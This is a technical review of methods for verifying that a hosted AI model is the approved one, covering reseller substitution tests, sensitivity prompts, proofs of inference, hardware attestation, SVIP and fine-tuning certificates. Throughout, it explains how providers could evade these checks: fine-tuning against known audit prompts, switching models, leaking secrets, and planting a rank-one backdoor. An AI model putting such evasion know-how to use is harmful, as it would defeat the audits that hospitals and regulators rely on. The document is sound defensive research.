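It uses facts near the limit of what the official model can recall, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. The official model must give the same answer repeatedly, and other models must tend not to give it, but the answer doesn't have to be right. In a test of four models, each matched its own recorded answers 84% to 93% of the time, while the other three matched them 44% to 79% of the time. Easier questions separated the models less well because all of them could answer them, and even the official model answered harder ones inconsistently.

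The auditor first asks the official model the chosen questions again to measure how often its answers change. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 1.3% on 224 questions. Because the measured rate could be low by chance, the method uses its 99% upper confidence bound, about 4.4%. A binomial test then rejects a reseller whose mismatch rate is too high for that bound, which means above about 7% if all 224 answers are usable. One reseller's Sonnet endpoint had a mismatch rate of 43.8%.

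Among 16 commercial models, the method caught all 155 substitutions with a model that was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of honest endpoints or in 30 tests with altered settings. It missed 13 of 85 substitutions with a more expensive model, which resellers have little reason to make. When a budget model handled only some of the requests, two rounds of questions detected it 95% of the time once its share reached 15% to 34%, depending on the pair of models.

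On six real reseller platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints failed, and six of those seven were sold as Claude models. Cheaper endpoints also seemed more likely to fail. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the cheap version failed on five of them, while the expensive version failed on one. These results show that the answers differed from the official ones, but not why.

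Such questions are cheap to replace, which helps keep them secret. The researchers spent $7.07 to generate 3,696 of them for six leading models. Auditing an endpoint advertised as GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

The experiments covered substitution by other models. They did not show that the method can detect a lightly fine-tuned copy of the right model, which would probably remember most of the same facts.

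### Prompts chosen for sensitivity

Detecting small changes requires more sensitive prompts, just as it required more sensitive inputs for image models. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) and *RESF* (Hu and colleagues) both search for prompts whose first output token is likely to change when someone alters the weights. Both need the original weights to make the prompts, but only the model's text output to run the check.

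ESF looks for prompts that produce large values in the layer just before the output, because these values magnify the effect of any change in the last layer's weights. SDBF's queries do the same for images. To allow for random sampling, the verifier records the 50 most probable first tokens for each prompt and rejects the model if it returns any other token. An unmodified model always passes if it samples only from its top 50.

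When the provider sampled from the top 100 tokens instead, Bai and colleagues reported false alarms in 11.2% of checks with one prompt and 2.8% with five. This drop is puzzling, because a rule that rejects after any unexpected token should raise more false alarms with five prompts than with one. A verifier should measure the false-alarm rate again before relying on it.

RESF looks for prompts to which the original model nearly always gives the same first token, but where a small change in the weights would alter the probabilities sharply. If H(x) is the entropy of the first token, which is low when one token dominates, and θ stands for the weights, the search maximises

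$$J(x)=\|\nabla_\theta H(x)\|_2-\lambda H(x)$$

where λ sets how much weight to give to stable answers.

The verifier then sends each prompt up to 100 times and applies two rules. The first rejects the model if a token outside the recorded list appears too early. The second checks the proportions of the listed tokens while allowing for a different temperature. Suppose the original model answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature squares these probabilities and rescales them to 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature can make "Sure" more common than "Yes", so an endpoint that answered "Sure" most of the time would fail.

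The next table shows the range of detection rates across five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights.

| Change to the model | ESF, 1 prompt | ESF, 5 prompts | RESF, 1 prompt | RESF, 5 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all weights | 72–100% | 100% | 75–88% | over 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning the last three layers | 46–95% | 100% | 50–73% | over 99.9% |
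| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 56–80% | at least 99.8% | 32–64% | at least 97.8% |
| 8-bit weights | 43–66% | at least 99.2% | 38–82% | at least 97.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 56–81% | at least 99.6% | 62–86% | over 99.9% |

Five prompts together detected more altered models than five independent prompts would. In ESF, this is because Bai and colleagues choose prompts that produce very different internal values, which raised detection from 61.6% to 88.2% in one test with two prompts. Hu and colleagues chose theirs at random, so that explanation doesn't apply to their result. Their lowest single-prompt rate for LoRA was 32%. Five independent prompts at that rate would detect 85% of altered models, well below the 97.8% they report. Planning for 85% would be safer.

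Even so, both methods are far better at detecting 8-bit weights than the tests that use ordinary prompts. But their prompts look like gibberish. Ordinary 20-token passages had a perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, of about 20. RESF prompts averaged 5,729 and ESF prompts more than five million. A provider could easily filter them out, and RESF's repeated requests would make them even easier to spot.

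Both groups tried to hide the prompts. Hu and colleagues spread the unusual tokens through 100 tokens of normal text, which cut perplexity to 32. Bai and colleagues restricted their search to prompts close in meaning to a natural sentence, which cut perplexity to 66 but also lowered detection to 27.6% with one prompt and 93.4% with five. A provider might still recognize low-perplexity prompts by training a detector on them that uses other signs.

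### The choice of challenges

*Trust from afar*, a 2026 study, compares challenges by counting the queries needed to expose backdoored, compressed, fine-tuned or adaptive versions of GPT-2, a small early language model. The choice of challenges affected detection more than the kind of modification did. One responder that switched between models passed challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A backdoored model passed every ordinary kind of challenge but failed the first one designed with the trigger in mind.

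The first result supports using several kinds of prompt in every check, so that a provider prepared for one kind is still tested on the others. The second is less encouraging for a hospital than it sounds, because a verifier rarely knows the trigger.

Prompts also matter in larger models. The rank test's score for 4-bit Gemma was 0.392 on conversations, 0.297 on mathematics and 0.136 on programming tasks. But the kind of change also mattered a great deal in these models, since the test failed to detect 8-bit weights on all three kinds of prompt. GPT-2 may not be a good guide to how much each factor matters in a modern model.

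*Trust from afar* also points out that no statistical test can rule out a provider switching models during an audit, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof to each response.

### Fine-tuning aimed at the check

Only two of these studies measure how well a model passes after someone has trained it with the check in mind.

Bai and colleagues split their 500 ESF prompts in half and gave one half to a simulated adversary, which fine-tuned the last three layers of a small model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, while trying to keep the likely first tokens for those prompts unchanged. Detection with a single known prompt fell to zero, while detection with the unseen half decreased only slightly. This resembles the IBSF result for images, and here too the paper does not report how much of the intended change survived. The text also describes the experiment as ordinary fine-tuning, while the figure caption describes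 a backdoor. The result is encouraging, but because of these problems a laboratory should repeat the test on its own model.

Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"*, consider a provider that knows the audit method and the kind of prompts it uses, but not the exact prompts. The provider fine-tunes a cheaper model to imitate a more expensive one from the same family. In three pairs of models, the tuned model passed the MMD test in 23%, 40% and 60% of trials, up from 7%, 33% and 43% before tuning, while the genuine models passed in at least 97%. Repeating the audit with fresh prompts would widen that gap. If the trials are independent, a model that passes 60% of the time would pass three audits in a row 22% of the time.

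The studies cover the following changes:

| Study | Ordinary fine-tuning | Compression or substitution | Training aimed at the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cai and colleagues | No | Yes | No |
| *KBF* | No | Yes | No |
| Hu and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Trust from afar* | Yes | Yes | Adaptive variants, including switching |
| Bai and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, with half the prompts known |
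| Zhang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes, with the kind of prompt known |

Nobody in this group has tried targeted fine-tuning against the rank test. A laboratory with an open-weight model could test this using the leaked-and-reserved design used for images. It would train a copy to keep the original's distribution of answers on 1,000 known prompts while changing its behaviour elsewhere, then run the rank test on 1,000 prompts left out of the training. Preserving a whole distribution for each prompt is stricter than preserving one label, so the test may be harder to pass even on the known prompts. A provider that runs its own servers can avoid that difficulty by sending the known prompts to the original model.

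## Evidence that does not depend on secret queries

A hospital that suspects a leak can send fresh queries, but these will usually miss a change that affects one scan in a million, and they cannot show which model read yesterday's scans. Other kinds of evidence can fill these gaps, but all of them require the provider to do more, such as publish a commitment, compute proofs, return internal values or run special chips. The hospital should therefore write these requirements into the contract before it buys the service.

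### Proofs that an answer came from the approved weights

The strongest evidence is a cryptographic proof attached to the answer, as *Trust from afar* proposes. The proof relies on a commitment to the model's weights, similar to the one that fixes the expected answers in advance. As Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), an auditor can sign this commitment after approving the model. The provider then proves, for a customer's input, that the answer came from the committed model. The test laboratory has to confirm once that the committed weights are the approved ones, because otherwise the proof doesn't show that the approved model produced the answer.

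Many of these proofs turn the computation into polynomials. Each step in the network becomes an equation between whole numbers, and the prover combines the equations into a polynomial that is zero everywhere only if they all hold. The verifier tests it at a random point. If an equation fails, the polynomial is not zero everywhere, and a polynomial of degree D over a field of q elements then passes the test with probability at most

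$$\frac{D}{q}$$

With D in the thousands and q near 2²⁵⁶, a false proof practically never passes. The random point usually comes from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, so the prover can't choose it and the verifier has no key that could leak. A zero-knowledge proof also reveals nothing about the weights except that the statement is true.

Until recently, such proofs took too long for models of useful size. *ZKTorch* (2025) took 599 seconds for GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, while ZKML, an earlier system, took 3,601 on the same hardware. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, proved 4,096 tokens through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. He also gives figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. The hardware behind these times differs:

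| System | Model | Text covered | Time to prove | Proof size | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One prompt | 388 seconds | 183 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | Yes |

A Sable proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens, and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. But the hospital doesn't need a proof for every summary. As in the monthly check of patients' scans, it can collect a month's answers, draw 459 at random and only then demand proofs, for about $29. If all 459 proofs are valid, the hospital can rule out, at the 1% significance level, that more than 1% of the month's answers came from something other than the committed model, even if the provider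 switches between models.

A random sample is no better than secret queries at finding a backdoor that someone uses twice a year. To catch such a backdoor, the hospital needs a proof with every answer, or at least the right to demand one whenever a doctor disputes an answer.

Proof systems also differ in what they prove. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default proves only one token, the most likely next token given the text so far. It does not check random sampling or detect whether the provider cut a reply short. Sable covers every generated token, the sampling and the stopping rule, but it is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal a provider's secret weights.

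Both systems produce proofs for a whole-number version of the model, while ordinary servers use floating-point arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely token as the 16-bit original at only 86.3% of positions. For two newer models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals in general knowledge and school mathematics. Honest answers would fail verification unless the regulator approved the whole-number version and the provider served it.

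None of these three systems targets X-ray classifiers, but computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle for such classifiers. ResNet50 needs about four billion multiplications per image, roughly 30,000 times fewer than a 32-billion-parameter model needs for 4,096 tokens.

### Checking part of the computation

The provider can avoid most of this overhead by proving only a random part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a simple four-step version.

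1. The provider runs the model and commits to every neuron's output, as well as to the weights.
2. The verifier then sends a random challenge, which selects a path through the network from an output neuron back to the input, with one neuron per layer.
3. The provider reveals the weights and values that feed each neuron on the path.
4. The verifier recomputes each of those neurons and compares the results.

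For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds to produce a zkLLM proof. The evidence is about 3.4 MB and reveals some of the weights, so a provider that wants to keep them secret may refuse to share it.

The method works because a different model produces different values almost everywhere. Every layer differed measurably between the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, though the difference in the first block was only about 0.013. The verifier's threshold must be smaller than such differences but larger than the rounding errors in an honest run, which makes a lighter fine-tune hard to detect.

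A provider that forges the values is harder to catch. The researchers tried several ways of forging them for Llama-2-7B, and all failed. But if only one neuron in a layer of N is inconsistent, a random path finds it with probability at most 1/N. For a layer of 4,096 neurons, a 99% chance of finding it takes about 18,900 paths, or some 64 GB of evidence at 3.4 MB per path. The researchers suggest that two-class classifiers avoid this problem because a cheater can only flip the answer. That seems doubtful, since one altered value near the end of the network may be enough to flip it.

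*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) combines sampling with zero-knowledge proofs and keeps ordinary floating-point arithmetic. The provider commits to what it computed and proves randomly chosen blocks, each within a stated rounding tolerance. The chance of including a bad block follows the same formula as for random queries, and the default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation is bad. The provider derives the sample from a hash, so it can retry in search of a favourable one. With 105 samples from each part of the computation, each attempt has a 2⁻¹⁰⁵ chance of escaping detection, and 2⁶⁴ attempts raise that chance to about 2⁻⁴¹. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 691 samples per part and 6.6 times as much proving work.

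A provider can therefore skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. This tolerance is reasonable for catching a provider that uses a cheaper model for whole replies, but poor for medical notes, where a provider could change "no fracture" to "a fracture" and still produce a valid proof. The method is also still slow. When an outsider supplied the randomness, a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a graphics processor.

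### Signed measurements from the hardware

With hardware attestation, the hospital relies on a chip instead of a proof. Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how this works in a language-model service the company sells. When the server starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the firmware, the operating system's core and the software that runs the model. It signs them with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with published values before it sends any data.

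Attestation can also prevent the provider from switching models. The protected area creates a key pair and includes the public key in the signed evidence. The customer encrypts each request with that key, so the provider's other machines cannot read the request and answer it with a cheaper model.

Cohere does not list the model's weights among the measured items. If the weights are in a separate file, the measured software must compare their hash with the approved one when it loads them. Otherwise, a server with backdoored weights could produce a genuine signature. A hospital should ask for this check and have an independent reviewer read the source code and rebuild the software to confirm that the fingerprints match.

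Attestation suits a busy service better than the proofs do, because the provider computes no proofs and the customer checks the evidence once per session. But it needs particular hardware, and Song notes that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Song also notes that the customer must trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and the chip's resistance to eavesdropping. A leaked key can defeat attestation too, since anyone who extracts a chip's signing key can sign false measurements. A provider that owns the servers has more opportunity than most to try this.

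### SVIP and its secret

*SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks open-weight language models with much less computation. It is designed for platforms where customers rent computing power from strangers. The provider returns its reply along with about 4 KB of data computed from the model's last internal layer.

The platform first trains several small networks. It then gives the customer a 48-bit secret and the provider only an encoded version. The provider combines the encoded secret with the model's internal values for the prompt and returns the result. One of the small networks predicts a label from that result, and another computes the correct label from the prompt and the secret. The customer accepts if the two labels are close enough.

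In tests on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, the check wrongly flagged an honest provider on 3.0% to 4.4% of prompts. It accepted a smaller substitute model, with up to about 7 billion parameters, on at most 2.5% of prompts. One prompt is therefore not enough to accuse a provider, but 30 are enough. If the errors are independent and the customer tolerates up to ten flags, each kind of mistake happens less than once in ten million 30-prompt checks. Each prompt adds less than 0.01 seconds of work for the provider or the customer.

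These error rates are for substitution by much smaller models, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would detect a lightly fine-tuned copy of the right one. The returned data also describe only the prompt, so on their own they do not show that the same model wrote the reply.

The check also depends heavily on its secret. In a version without one, a provider could compute a passing result without running any language model, and this succeeded 99.9% of the time. With the secret in place, Sun and colleagues tested two ways in which it can wear out:

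- A provider that sees enough prompts under one secret can train a small network to imitate the right model's data. For Llama-2-13B, this succeeded less than half the time with up to 400 prompts. The researchers suggest a new secret after 400 to 600.
- A provider that poses as many customers can collect secrets with their encoded versions and learn to decode others. With 10,000 pairs it recovered none. With 200,000 it recovered 12% to 40%, and with a million up to 92%.

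The researchers would retrain the whole system after 200,000 secrets, which allows 80 to 120 million prompts. They treat any success rate below 50% as safe, which is too lenient for a hospital. Retraining takes less than 1.5 hours on one graphics processor, and doing it after every 10,000 secrets of 400 prompts each would still allow four million prompts between retrainings. If the platform's store of secrets leaks, the check gives no protection until the platform replaces them.

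### Certificates for fine-tuned models

A lawful update requires a different kind of evidence, because the new weights are supposed to differ from the old ones. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, let a developer prove in zero knowledge that an update stays within an agreed limit. If W₀ is a block of the original weights and W* the updated block, the change is Δ = W* − W₀. The certificate can limit it in three ways:

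| Limit | Meaning | Time to prove | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | The square root of the sum of squared changes is at most ε | 19.2 seconds | 67 KB |
| Rank | Δ is a sum of at most r simple patterns, each a column of numbers times a row | 28.6 seconds | 2.2 KB |
| Sparsity | At most k individual weights have changed | 49.4 seconds | 15 KB |

The times are for one block of about 17 million weights. Certifying a fine-tuned GPT-2 took 6.2 minutes and produced a 1.7 MB proof that took 10.5 milliseconds to check. The prototype simulates some of its cryptography, so a real system's times and proof sizes may differ. Shang and colleagues also prove that certificates this short need some such structure. For arbitrary changes to a fixed share of the weights, a proof that must hold even against an adversary with unlimited computing power grows in proportion to the model's size.

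The rank test uses the same random-point argument as the proofs of inference and is very reliable. The norm test multiplies every entry of Δ by a random +1 or −1, adds up the results and rejects if any of 40 such sums is too large. The proof that this works is flawed because it uses an inequality that limits how often a sum is large to limit how often one is small. With the published threshold, the test should reject a change spread over many weights and 1.5 times the permitted size only about 13% of the time, whereas the paper reports 99.6%. The change would have to be about 2.7 times the permitted size for a 99% chance of rejection. Anyone who wants to use the norm certificate should recalculate the threshold first.

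Even a correct certificate limits only how much the weights can differ, not how much the answers can. The weights of the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B differ by only about 5% in relative norm, but the base model just continues text, while the chat model follows instructions and refuses harmful requests.

A rank limit does not prevent this either. The simplest possible change has rank one and adds a single pattern uvᵀ to a layer:

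$$(W_0+uv^{\top})x=W_0x+(v\cdot x)\,u$$

If v·x is zero for ordinary scans and large for scans with a trigger, this one pattern is a backdoor. Under a sparsity limit, one changed weight can be enough if nothing limits its size. For example, raising the constant term of a linear classifier far enough makes every answer "positive".

Limiting the norm as well rules out such extreme values, but a small change can still flip an answer. A weight change of norm ε can move a linear classifier's score by up to ε times the norm of the input. If ε is 0.1 and the input's norm is 30, the score can move by 3, enough to flip an answer whose score was 2. In a deep network, later layers can amplify the effect.

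A certificate is still useful to a regulator who wants to know whether a "minor update" really is minor. The regulator also needs tests of the new model's behaviour, and a proof of inference or attestation to show that the provider serves the certified weights.

### Valid proofs about known test data

Those tests can fail in a way that cryptography cannot prevent. Luck and colleagues studied schemes in which a provider proves, without revealing its model, that the model is accurate or fair on an auditor's data. They found that a provider that knew the data in advance could pass with more than 99% accuracy, although the same model scored below 30% on fresh data from the same source. The proofs were valid, but they covered only the data in the audit. Six of nine published schemes were at least partly vulnerable. Most of the experiments used decision trees on tables of personal data, and the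 results for neural networks were preliminary.

Even with a proof, this case has the same problem as a leaked query set. The provider had seen the data before it made the commitment, so the commitment did not rule out fine-tuning on that data.

The remedy is to change the order. The provider commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test data, and only then does the provider prove how the model performs on them. The data no longer have to stay secret once the commitment exists, since the provider cannot change the model to fit them. If the auditor measures accuracy on n random examples, the chance that the result is off by more than δ is at most

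$$2e^{-2n\delta^2}$$

With 10,000 examples, the measured accuracy is within two percentage points of the true accuracy more than 99.9% of the time. Getting within one percentage point equally often takes 40,000 examples. Both numbers are much larger than the 459 needed for an integrity check because the auditor is estimating an error rate that could have any value, while an integrity check only looks for a single mismatch.

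A hospital needs such a test when the provider commits to an updated model that the hospital's laboratory cannot inspect. Each later update needs new test data. If the laboratory has confirmed that the committed weights are the approved ones, the hospital does not need the test to establish integrity.

### What each option covers

None of these options detects a backdoor that was already in the original model, because a faithful copy includes it. The developer, the regulator or an independent laboratory has to look for one before approval, and some backdoors are practically impossible to find even then.

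| Threat | Proof of inference | Sampled proof | Attestation | SVIP | Fine-tuning certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked queries | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected | Weakens after several hundred prompts under one secret | Unaffected |
| Leaked key | Unaffected | Unaffected if the random choice follows the commitment | Unaffected by a leaked query key, but fails if a chip's signing key leaks | Fails if its secret leaks | Unaffected |
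| Altered weights | Exposes any wrong answer it covers | Exposes large changes, may miss small ones | Exposes them if the measured software checks the weights | Shown for much smaller substitutes | Limits the size of the change, not its effect |
| Switched models | Exposes switching if the hospital picks answers afterwards | The same, within its tolerance | Prevents switching if only the attested server can read requests | Exposes a smaller model if it processed the prompt | No protection alone |
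| Backdoor already in the original | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
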